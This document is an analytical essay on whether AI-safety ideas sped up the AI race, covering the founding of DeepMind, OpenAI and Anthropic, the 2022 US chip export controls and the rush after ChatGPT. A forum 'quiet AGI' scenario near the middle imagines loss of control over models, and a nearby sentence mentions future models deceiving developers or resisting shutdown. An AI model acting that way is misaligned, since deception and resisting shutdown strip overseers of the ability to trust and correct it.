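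At this point, Yudkowsky mainly contributed an introduction. Legg's interest in AGI also had academic roots. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, he recalls trying in his thesis to define intelligence mathematically, using Marcus Hutter's theory of an ideal learning agent. LessWrong's *Book review* quotes Mallaby's line that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". Hassabis would probably have worked on AI anyway.

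If Thiel had never met Hassabis, other investors would probably have turned up later, and a similar company might have found money two to four years after DeepMind did. Thiel invested partly because the idea was so unfashionable, and by late 2012 he had stopped investing, partly because he thought it had become too mainstream. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, though Facebook had offered more. Torres allows for a later start, writing that without the summit DeepMind might not have got off the ground, "or at least not when it did".

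DeepMind's aim of building AGI is harder to explain by commerce alone. Fortune (2025) quotes an interview in which Sam Altman, who later co-founded OpenAI, said that in 2014 people "were afraid to talk to me" because he wanted to start an AGI effort. By then, technology companies were paying well for AI that could recognize images and speech, but few of their executives talked about general intelligence. Hassabis turned down Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, because Zuckerberg didn't seem to think AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Without the safety community, DeepMind might have had a narrower goal as well as a later start.

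### OpenAI and the fear of Google

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014, too late to influence DeepMind's founding or its sale. But it did reach Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who started the discussions that led to OpenAI. Musk recommended it on Twitter that August, and Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, praised it on his blog in February 2015. The claim that the book influenced them therefore passes the hoop test, which means the claim remains plausible but isn't proven.

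Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made his emails with Altman public. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the first important exchange, as does a fuller collection, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied that this was "probably worth a conversation".

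Like those who argue that commerce already drives the race, Altman assumed that AI would be built anyway. But he also thought it mattered a great deal who built it first, and concluded that he should enter the race. Critics say the researchers' framing encourages similar reasoning. A month later, Altman described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it to empower individuals.

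The emails were private, but Altman was courting a rich donor whose fears were well known. PC Gamer, after reading the trial exhibits, says Altman "absolutely leans into" Musk's worries about who would control AGI. The emails are therefore better evidence of what persuaded Musk than of what Altman believed.

Musk's own messages are more convincing. In February 2016 he told Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He gave this fear of domination as a reason for OpenAI to pay whatever it took to hire the best people, and it led directly to a decision to spend more.

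Musk's resentment alone doesn't explain the founding of OpenAI. He had tried to buy DeepMind in 2014 and lost to Google, and Mallaby thinks he was still bitter a year later. He had also fallen out with Google co-founder Larry Page, who thought it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. But Altman planned a nonprofit whose board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, which resentment alone doesn't explain. Musk wanted to change the proposed structure, but he kept the nonprofit.

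OpenAI's founders also used the idea of an intelligence explosion when they discussed what to publish. In January 2016 a correspondent sent Musk a blog post arguing that open AI research could be dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, accepted that openness could help "someone unscrupulous" to build an unsafe AI that improved very rapidly. He concluded, and Musk agreed, that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI, though sharing helped with recruitment in the meantime.

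Commerce is just as visible in the same emails. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI later said that as a nonprofit it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others. In early 2016 Brockman listed what rivals were paying. One researcher was getting $800,000 a year at Facebook, another was getting $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock at Google, and Apple was offering people $550,000. OpenAI joined an already fierce contest for staff, then raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000 to counter offers from DeepMind.

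The larger investments came later, for ordinary business reasons. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. That June, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had written to the company's leaders that he was "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft trailed Google in training AI models. His email, released in the US government's antitrust case against Google, is strong evidence of commercial rivalry.

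On 3 February 2023, Altman wrote of Yudkowsky on Twitter that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (quoted in Smoking Robot, 2023). He added that Yudkowsky had interested "many of us" in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding, and "was critical in the decision to start openai".

Altman took part in that decision, so his testimony has some value as evidence. But he was also teasing a man who had accused people like him of endangering humanity, and he said in the same thread that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. The published emails from 2015 and early 2016 mention Google and DeepMind many times and never mention Yudkowsky, although the court released only a selection. Yudkowsky probably influenced OpenAI mostly through Bostrom, who drew on his work, and through the existence of DeepMind. The claim that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else is much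 harder to believe, given what Sutskever and other engineers contributed.

### The departure to Anthropic

Dario Amodei led safety work at OpenAI and also pushed for larger language models. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao reports that he wanted a model capable enough to discuss human values with people, so that their feedback could train it. After GPT-2, he argued that OpenAI should build a much larger model as fast as possible but not release it at once, because a long lead would leave time for safety work. Some colleagues preferred to increase the size gradually.

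The resulting model, GPT-3, came out in 2020. Concern about safety was one reason for building it quickly, but other leaders had their own reasons. Sutskever wanted to test his ideas about scale, Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to take the biggest possible step. Any of these reasons might have been enough on its own.

Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They distrusted Altman and disagreed with OpenAI's approach to safety. Hao thinks they also wanted more control over AI development. By then they had helped establish scaling laws, which predict how a model improves with more data, computing power and size. These laws implied that each new generation of models would cost far more, and one person who left told Hao that the group was therefore "on a clock". Waiting would have made it harder to start a competitor.

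Anthropic's early funding also came from people worried about AI. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who became convinced of the danger by reading Yudkowsky's blog posts, led a $124 million investment round and put in $25 million himself. Torres therefore asks why people who fear an AI race keep funding new companies that join it.

A purely commercial company might have taken Anthropic's place. Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere in 2019 to sell language models to businesses. He had helped invent the Transformer, a type of neural network now standard in language models. Two Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021, partly because Google would not release their chatbot. But neither company became as large a rival to OpenAI as Anthropic did. Anthropic had much of the team that built GPT-3, and shared worries about safety helped keep that team together.

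Commercial investment paid for most of Anthropic's growth after its founding. Amazon's first $4 billion was more than thirty times Tallinn's entire funding round. OpenAI was also thinking like an ordinary company by October 2022, when Altman told its board in an email that releasing a small free model would make it "harder for new efforts to get funded" (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

### Habryka's judgement and the replies to it

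Oliver Habryka runs the LessWrong forum, and his organisation, Lightcone, provided offices in Berkeley for people working on risks of human extinction. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023), he explained why he no longer wanted to help the safety community grow. He thought it had played "a pretty substantial role in the founding of the three leading AGI labs" and had probably had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines", meaning that it had brought powerful AI closer. He also said he was quite uncertain.

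Habryka had two further reasons. He thought that learning about the risks of AGI had made people race towards it instead of holding back. He also blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's comparisons of a model's answers to train it to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed an influential version in 2017, which later helped turn language models into products. This is a criticism of technical safety work, which could have had the same effect even if nobody had mentioned decisive advantage.

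The presence of safety-minded people at all three companies does not show what would have happened without them. Habryka himself suggested that their large contribution to progress may instead be because ideas about AGI attract clever people who are open to strange possibilities, and who might have been good at AI research anyway. Hinton, Sutskever, Yann LeCun and Hassabis would very likely have worked on AI even if LessWrong had never existed.

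The economist Tyler Cowen accepted the claim of influence but was far less troubled by it. In Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community*, he called the influence "truly remarkable" and argued that interest in funding AI safety is inseparable from AI progress, because few people would care about safety without that progress. Torres went further than Habryka and found it plausible that there would be no AGI race without the people who warn about AI.

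Others replied to Habryka that rival companies would have appeared anyway. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable, but the LessWrong reviewer of his book is unconvinced because much of the history concerns personal quarrels between a few men. Such quarrels can easily determine which company appears in which year, but are less likely to determine whether large technology companies compete over a profitable technology.

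### The commercial record

Google started Google Brain in 2011, before OpenAI existed and without help from DeepMind. The decisive event came in 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Sutskever entered ImageNet, a contest in recognizing objects in photographs. They trained a neural network on two graphics cards made for video games. For 15.3% of the images, none of the network's five guesses was right, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry.

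Companies responded within months. Cade Metz describes in *Genius Makers* (2021) how Google, Microsoft, DeepMind and the Chinese search company Baidu bid for the three researchers' tiny company that December, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. In 2013, Baidu opened a deep learning institute and Facebook hired LeCun to run a new AI laboratory. These companies wanted better search, advertising and speech recognition, and a belief in superintelligence would have added little to their reasons.

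Google also developed the Transformer, the main technical ingredient of today's language models. Eight researchers introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) while working on machine translation. It was easier to train on many chips at once than earlier designs. In the same year, researchers at Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, which found that performance improved regularly with more data in translation, language modelling and other tasks. OpenAI's better-known work on scaling laws came out in 2020.

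The following table compares some of the largest language models of the period. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Model | Developer | First announced | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Google | October 2018 | 0.34 billion |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion |
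| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion |
| LaMDA | Google | May 2021 | 137 billion |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion |

If OpenAI had never built GPT-3, and the largest models at other companies had grown tenfold a year from Microsoft's 17 billion parameters, one of them would have reached GPT-3's size in early 2021, about nine months after GPT-3. If they had grown only threefold a year, this would have taken until spring 2022, almost two years after GPT-3.

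These estimates of the delays are probably too low, because OpenAI influenced the other companies. Google's researchers compared BERT directly with OpenAI's first GPT model, and GPT-2's success encouraged others to build larger models. Without OpenAI, models might have started smaller and grown more slowly.

Hao bases her case against inevitability on what executives were willing to pay for. She reports that Google's leaders rejected a proposal by Jeff Dean, then head of its AI research, to pool computing power for one giant model, and changed their minds only after ChatGPT appeared. A Chinese researcher told her that no team in China would have received $1 billion for such a vague goal. But Google had trained PaLM, three times the size of GPT-3, seven months before ChatGPT appeared, so its leaders were evidently more hesitant about products than about large models.

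GPT-3 was also cheap enough that Google, Microsoft or Facebook could have paid to train it many times over. The cloud company Lambda estimated in 2020 that renting enough chips to train it would cost about $4.6 million. OpenAI was unusually confident that a much larger model would be worth having, partly because its founders believed in AGI.

### A world without the warnings

A "quiet AGI" scenario that has circulated on safety researchers' forums describes how AI might have developed through commerce alone. In it, Yudkowsky never speaks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, and nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. The 2012 ImageNet result still happens, and the Transformer still comes out of work on translation. Google, Microsoft and Chinese companies then sell language models as a dull cloud service for help desks and purchasing departments.

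Progress in this world is slower at first. Useful language models don't spread through offices until 2025, and companies start spending billions on training around the start of 2027. By then chips are much better and more plentiful, so capability rises very quickly. The companies connect the models to their own systems with few precautions, because hardly anyone has thought about losing control of them. The scenario ends with a faster and more dangerous transition than the one it replaces.

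Its author presents it as a story, not as evidence, but it exposes a weakness in simple estimates of acceleration. Starting later doesn't necessarily mean finishing later by the same amount. Suppose the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every year whatever AI companies do. A company that started five years late could then get 32 times as much for its money, and could go through several generations of models in the time one originally took.

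This argument rests on the questionable assumption that costs would fall anyway. Video games would have kept graphics chips improving, but AI companies' spending paid for much of the recent progress in AI chips and data centres. AI researchers also found many of the savings by working with large models. If costs halved only every two years in the quiet world, the late company would get less than six times as much for its money, and much more of the original delay would remain.

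The scenario may also be too pessimistic about ordinary companies. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day because users had taught it to post abuse, and this embarrassment gave companies a reason to control what their models said. In 2021 Google researchers found that training a model on many tasks phrased as instructions made it better at following new ones, which offered another way to build a useful assistant. Commercial pressure would therefore have produced some safety work, but companies would have had much less reason to investigate whether a future model might deceive its developers or resist being shut down.

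### What the framing changed

The easiest effect to see is on the number of rivals, since researchers' ideas probably added two serious competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepMind added little to the count after 2014 because Google owned it, although its existence frightened Musk into backing OpenAI. In the contest model, going from three equal rivals to five raises total spending by a fifth. The real figure could be higher or lower, since these companies were far from equal and their staff would otherwise have strengthened other laboratories.

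This effect has probably shrunk since 2022. Once ChatGPT had shown that people wanted chatbots, companies such as the French start-up Mistral could raise money on commercial grounds alone. Even without this effect, the market would have attracted new entrants by now, but they would have had less experience and the older companies would have had a longer lead.

It seems plausible that large-scale language models arrived one to five years earlier than they otherwise would have, most likely two or three. The lower end assumes that Google or Microsoft would have continued roughly on their early 2020 course. The upper end assumes that they would have waited much longer without OpenAI's example. Participants in the debate over Habryka's post also tended to guess five years or less, and one put the chance of more than a decade at about 3%.

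Altman might have started some AI company even without the framing, so the framing accounts for only part of OpenAI's effect. If OpenAI brought large models forward by three years, and there was an 80% chance that it would not have existed without fear of superintelligence, then the framing brought large models forward by an expected 2.4 years through OpenAI. The three years and the 80% are both judgements. The effect on when AGI arrives is probably smaller, for the reason the quiet scenario illustrates.

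Safety researchers influenced the companies' safety commitments more than either of the other outcomes. DeepMind's founders pressed Google for an ethics and safety board when they sold the company. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any other safety-minded project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Anthropic promised in 2023 to hold back models whose dangers it could not yet control. Companies interested only in sales might have promised privacy and polite chatbots, but they would have been unlikely to make these commitments.

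Rivalry weakened some of these commitments. Musk attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board in 2015 and helped launch OpenAI a few months later, which Hassabis regarded as a betrayal. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before releasing it. This is good evidence that the founders' worries could delay a product. But according to the LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history, a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release its chatbot led OpenAI to rush out ChatGPT.

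## The US chip export controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the US government stopped companies from selling the best AI chips to China. It also cut off much of the equipment China needed to make such chips itself. Critics say that researchers' ideas, which had already influenced the founders and donors of AI companies, also influenced the government's decision.

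### What the controls restricted

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, summarized the new rules in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Exporters now needed a licence to send China any chip that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and its new H100, the chips that most AI developers wanted, exceeded both limits, and officials would deny most applications by default. Exporters also needed licences to supply items for Chinese supercomputers.

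The equipment controls applied to factories making processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, more advanced working memory, or flash storage with at least 128 layers. Licence applications for Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, while officials would decide case by case on factories owned by multinationals. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories make chips.

The foreign direct product rule extended the chip controls beyond American exports. It lets the US government control goods made abroad with American technology, so the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could not sell the restricted chips to China either.

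The controls count as state participation in a race because the US government accepted real costs to try to improve its position in AI relative to a rival. China supplied 21% of Nvidia's revenue in 2022, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), a history based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. The controls didn't make any American laboratory work faster, so they weren't racing in the strict sense.

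The decision came before the commercial boom that followed ChatGPT, so the boom cannot explain it. Officials began work on equipment controls during the transition after the 2020 election, and Biden had approved the plan by early 2022. In August 2022, officials privately told Nvidia that it needed licences for the A100 and H100.

Earlier commercial research did contribute to the controls. Ben Buchanan, who worked on them in the White House, says in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws and its GPT-3 model gave him and others confidence that computing power would be decisive. Fear of superintelligence had helped to create OpenAI, so safety researchers' framing could have contributed to the controls even if no official had read Bostrom.

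### The officials and their funders

Jason Matheny is the clearest link between the safety community and the controls. He researched existential risk at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and later ran IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. In 2019 he founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy. Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan worked there.

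By 2021 all four had joined the Biden administration. According to Transformer, WIRED traced the key work on the controls to people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Matheny, Chhabra and Buchanan. The Wire China gives a similar account and adds Khan and Chris McGuire, who came from a government commission on AI. Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect because he won the cooperation of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments.

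The group also needed a powerful patron. Buchanan says that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, "gave us a lot of rope" while Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine occupied most of the government.

RAND probably had little to do with the October rule. Matheny became its president in July 2022, after Biden had approved the plan, and Open Philanthropy's large grants to RAND for work on AI came in 2023. Critics who list RAND among the causes of American chip policy have a stronger argument about the later rules.

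### What they had written about AGI

Matheny had long known the arguments about extinction, but in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) he suggested that bioterrorism might be the most severe current risk. At IARPA he commissioned *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (Allen and Chan, 2017), which compared AI's likely military importance with that of nuclear weapons and aircraft. The paper argued that existing methods could already change warfare, so its case didn't depend on AGI. In September 2020 he urged Congress to work with allies on controlling chipmaking equipment to preserve America's advantage in AI.

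Buchanan's main writings from 2020 were about computing power. *The AI Triad* explained modern AI as a product of algorithms, data and computing power, and his article in Foreign Affairs argued that American strategists worried too much about data and too little about chips. Chhabra was known mainly as a China specialist. His paper *The China Challenge, Democracy, and U.S. Grand Strategy* (2019) dealt with the contest between democracy and authoritarianism.

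Khan wrote most directly about export controls. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020), he and Carrick Flynn, who had previously worked at Bostrom's institute, proposed denying China the equipment to make advanced chips. But they wanted democracies to keep selling China most chips, which would keep it dependent on them and let them refuse sales for harmful uses. The October rule followed their advice on equipment but restricted chip sales much more than they had proposed.

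The claim that researchers' framing influenced these officials therefore passes the hoop test, at least for Matheny, who must have known about Bostrom's ideas. But the group's publications from before they joined the government were mostly about China, supply chains and computing power, and give little sign that they expected the first country with AGI to dominate the world.

### Other explanations

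The US government officially justified the controls on military grounds. Officials wrote in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. They also argued that China deliberately mixed civilian and military research, which made it hard to tell who would end up using a chip. This gave them a reason unrelated to AGI to restrict the whole country.

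The rule also had precedents. It tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations that were already on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. In 2015, before CSET existed, the government had listed four of them because it believed their supercomputers were contributing to work on nuclear weapons.

However, the stated reasons are weak evidence of officials' motives. American law allows export controls for national security and foreign policy, so officials would have cited weapons whether they were worried about missiles or superintelligence.

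Chhabra has since cast some doubt on the official emphasis. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, recorded in September 2025, he said that the development of language models had been "a big focus" in 2022, and that nuclear modelling and weapons design were the easiest reasons for people to understand. He said these uses were real, but not on a scale that export controls would much affect. By then he was working for Anthropic, which supports strict controls and expects AI to become transformative soon, so he had some reason to stress AI in hindsight. Still, it is unusual for an architect of a policy to play down its official justification.

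A second explanation is that Biden's officials extended restrictions that Donald Trump's officials had begun. The first Trump administration acted against the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei, blacklisted the chipmaker SMIC, and pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling China its most advanced chipmaking machines. In 2020 it used the foreign direct product rule to stop TSMC from supplying Huawei. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), Sullivan credits his predecessors with pioneering this kind of restriction. A former Trump official told GZERO Media (2024) that AI had been a focus of export controls since a 2018 law on emerging technologies.

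The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence also helped lead to the controls. Congress had created it to study how AI could strengthen national security, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it. In its 2021 report, the Commission recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and said that the United States should stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. Gregory Allen, the co-author of Matheny's 2017 study, told The Wire China that CSET and the Commission were the two most influential outside institutions.

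But the Commission and the CSET network overlapped. Matheny was a commissioner, and McGuire led research for the Commission before joining the White House. Without the network, the Commission's report would therefore have been different too, though Schmidt and other commissioners had their own reasons for wanting America to lead.

### Sullivan's speech

Three weeks before the rule, Sullivan (2022) announced a change of doctrine in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project*. He said that staying a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies was no longer enough, and that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

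The rest of the speech doesn't suggest that Sullivan believed in decisive strategic advantage, though this passage sounds as if he did. He listed AI beside quantum computing, biotechnology and clean energy, and never mentioned AGI. He also pointed to the sanctions on Russia as proof that export controls could wear down an enemy's forces. His 2021 *Remarks* to the Commission's summit were about surveillance, censorship and the contest between democracies and autocracies.

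Chhabra traces the new doctrine to the Cold War. He says Western governments did not try to keep the Soviet Union just two generations behind, and that this idea became popular only after the Soviet collapse. ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained* supports part of this history. From the 1990s, allied governments mostly restricted particular items with identifiable weapons uses and stopped aiming controls at particular countries. Someone preparing for a possible war with China could want to return to the older approach without having any view on AGI.

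A Carnegie Endowment study (2026), based on interviews with 33 former Biden officials, concludes that the administration wanted to stay ahead technologically but thought neither country could defeat the other without catastrophic harm. That view is also hard to reconcile with a belief that AGI would soon give one side a decisive advantage. However, the interviewees were describing their China policy as a whole, and a few specialists could have held a different view.

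### Looking for traces of AGI

The clearest evidence that expectations of AGI were decisive would be a memo that used them to justify a nationwide ban instead of narrower bans on weapons laboratories. There might also be forecasts of when AGI would arrive, or calculations of how many chips China would need to build it. No such document is public, which isn't surprising, since the public cannot request Biden's White House papers until January 2030 and secret ones may stay closed for longer.

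Officials scored a chip's computing power by multiplying the trillions of operations it could do each second by the length in bits of the numbers it used. A score of 4,800 or more could trigger the ban. The A100 does up to 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which AI developers often use, so it scores 4,992. On the 64-bit numbers usual in weapons simulations, it does only 19.5 trillion and scores 1,248, which is below the threshold.

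The A100 therefore exceeded the threshold because of its performance on AI work. The same officials defined a supercomputer by its 64-bit and 32-bit performance, the usual measures for scientific simulation. This is good evidence that they meant to restrict AI itself, but it doesn't distinguish fear of AGI from fear of better drones and cyberattacks.

Chhabra also mentioned language models before ChatGPT was released. At an event on 30 September 2022, recorded in Brookings' *Global China* (2022), he explained that the restrictions on Nvidia concerned both computing power and the speed of connections between chips. He named large language models and weapons development among the government's concerns. This remark is better evidence of those concerns than statements made after ChatGPT's release, which may reflect hindsight.

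McGuire has come closest to describing a belief in AGI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, he recalls that officials in 2021 and 2022 had a theory that AI would improve exponentially with more computing power. Some were certain of it, while he thought it was a strong possibility. A model that could think as well as people, even at a few tasks, would be extremely valuable for war and intelligence. But he says they all thought the controls were worthwhile even if the theory was wrong.

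Buchanan likewise says the policy doesn't "need AGI assumptions", because weapons modelling and code-breaking already justified it. That may be true of the arguments he used in meetings, but it doesn't show why he spent almost two years on the subject. The claim was also convenient in late 2025, when the officials in power doubted that AGI was near. And since Buchanan, Chhabra and McGuire worked together on the policy, their accounts are weaker evidence than three independent ones would be.

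In 2022, Sullivan organized a classified exercise in the White House Situation Room. The participants considered trade wars, real wars and the possible arrival of AGI, according to Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, which summarizes a press interview with Sullivan. This suggests senior officials took AGI seriously enough to include it. But the exercise may have taken place after Biden approved the plan, and planners often study events they think unlikely.

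The belief that AI would improve rapidly with more computing power was probably necessary for the US to ban AI chip exports to all of China in 2022 (perhaps a 75% chance). There is perhaps a 15% chance that the ban required the belief that the first country to reach AGI would permanently dominate. Both figures are judgements, and one candid memo could change the second a great deal.

### What would have happened without the network

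The October rule had several parts, and some needed the network much more than others. The last column of the table gives estimates.

| Part of the rule | What already pointed that way | Likely outcome without the network |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on supplying military-linked supercomputers | Blacklistings from 2015 onwards | Much the same |
| Limits on chipmaking equipment | Measures against SMIC and ASML's sales; support in both parties | Similar but narrower limits, up to a year later |
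| Nationwide ban on the best AI chips | The measures against Huawei, a single company | A looser ban in 2023 or 2024 |

The chip ban is the part of the controls least likely to have happened on the same date without safety researchers' framing. The Wire China describes the ban as an extension of a plan that began with equipment, and an industry analyst told the publication that it was one of the biggest surprises.

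The Commerce Department on its own would probably have chosen weaker controls. When officials revised the rule in 2023, Commerce proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip roughly equal to the A800, a version of the A100 modified for the Chinese market. The White House and three other agencies refused. Gina Raimondo, who ran Commerce, later called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand", though she supported tightening other parts of the rule.

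On the other hand, pressure for a ban would have grown quickly after ChatGPT. Republicans in Congress were already demanding tougher controls, and by 2023 even people with no background in AI could see why China might want Nvidia's chips. China had also fired missiles into the seas around Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited in August 2022, which one former official said created an "enabling environment" for the controls. A delay of one to two years therefore seems more likely than no ban at all.

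The network had persuaded the government to ban the best AI chips early, but for the first year China could still buy something close to them. Nvidia responded to the controls with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly than the banned chips but were otherwise similar. Chinese companies could buy them legally until the revision of October 2023, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. Buchanan says he would now choose the 2023 limits from the beginning.

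### The people and their ideas

Ideas about superintelligence explain at most part of what these officials did. Chhabra already wanted a tougher policy on Chinese technology. Khan knew which machines China could not replace, which would have been useful to any administration that wanted to hurt China's chip industry. Biden reportedly told his team to "go for the jugular" in technological competition with China, though he wanted the chip controls to be narrow.

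The researchers' framing influenced policy more clearly through funding. Open Philanthropy gave CSET its large founding grant partly because it thought advanced AI could be very dangerous. CSET then employed specialists in chips and China, several of whom entered government. A funder can change policy this way even if no official adopts its view of AI. If Open Philanthropy had never worried about AI, Chhabra and Buchanan would probably still have joined the administration, but with fewer technical colleagues and a less developed plan.

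Predictions about scaling go beyond ordinary technical knowledge but stop short of the framing that critics object to. Someone could expect larger models to be much more useful to armies and companies without expecting an intelligence explosion. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes the controls as a bold act of foresight about AI's importance, and that foresight required only the prediction about scaling.

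Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) disagrees with Buchanan, arguing that the case for strict controls depends on superintelligence being near. Separating the parts of the rule makes the disagreement easier to resolve. Keeping chips from weapons laboratories makes sense whatever one believes about AGI. Refusing to sell them to any company in China, at great cost to Nvidia, makes sense only if AI will matter a great deal, but a large and lasting military advantage would be reason enough, even without superintelligence.

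Transformer attributes Biden's chip policy partly to fear of irreversible dominance, but it also says that idea spread in Washington only after ChatGPT's release, too late to have influenced the October rule. The idea more likely influenced later measures, such as the January 2025 framework that limited sales of AI chips around the world.

### Whether the controls eased the race or provoked it

Defenders of the controls say a larger American lead makes racing less dangerous. Chhabra thinks China would be much closer without the controls and that "we shouldn't try to make this a close race". McGuire argues that the controls hurt China more over time, because each new generation of models needs more chips.

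In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, if there are two teams and each knows the other's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A larger lead therefore reduces the chance of disaster only if enmity grows by a smaller proportion. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Doubling the lead to 0.4 cuts that chance to 20%. But if the measures that doubled the lead also doubled enmity to 1, the chance would still be 60%.

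Triolo, a critic of the controls, argues in The Cairo Review that they helped create the race they were meant to help the United States win, and made cooperation on AI safety much harder. He also worries that China might act against Taiwan, when it otherwise would not, if its government thought American companies were close to AGI using chips made there. China responded to the controls by restricting exports of critical minerals. But it had already been trying to make its own chips for years, and Chhabra thinks it had good reason to stop relying on American technology once Washington had acted against ZTE and Huawei.

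The size of the lead that the controls produced is also uncertain. According to testimony published by the Hudson Institute, Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, in large part because of the controls. But Chinese developers could smuggle chips or rent them from cloud companies abroad. In his 2026 conversation with McGuire, Mallaby put the US lead in AI models at only three to six months. McGuire thought a lead of 18 to 24 months would outweigh any Chinese advantage in putting AI to use.

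Even with a long lead over China, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still be racing one another, and the controls did not require them to use the extra time for safety. Buchanan says that a lead "buys us time" and is worth nothing if wasted, but he was talking about getting AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

Cooperation with China became harder but did not stop. China signed the declaration at Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, two weeks after the United States had tightened the controls. A year later, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

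## ChatGPT and the spending race among technology companies

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The response from Google, Microsoft and other large companies is the best evidence for the argument that commerce already drives the AI race. These companies had customers to win or lose and plenty of money, and their executives mostly explained their decisions in terms of market share.

### The months after ChatGPT

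ChatGPT had a million users within five days of its release. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million users in January 2023, and they could not recall a consumer internet service that had grown faster. In December 2022 Reuters reported that OpenAI had told investors to expect revenue of $1 billion in 2024. By the end of November 2026 OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

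Google had the most to lose, because search advertising brought in 57% of revenue at its parent company, Alphabet, in 2022. In December 2022, The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red", though chief executive Sundar Pichai later said he hadn't issued one himself. In January, the newspaper described an internal presentation about more than 20 new AI products. Google planned to speed up its safety and fairness reviews through a "green lane" and to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI.

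This is unusually direct evidence of racing, since a company decided to be less careful because of a rival. The presentation was for staff, so Google had little reason to use it to impress investors. Weeks earlier, Jeff Dean had told employees that Google had to move more cautiously than a small start-up because it had more reputation to lose. Google's managers changed their minds after seeing a popular product, a threat they could recognize without a theory of superintelligence.

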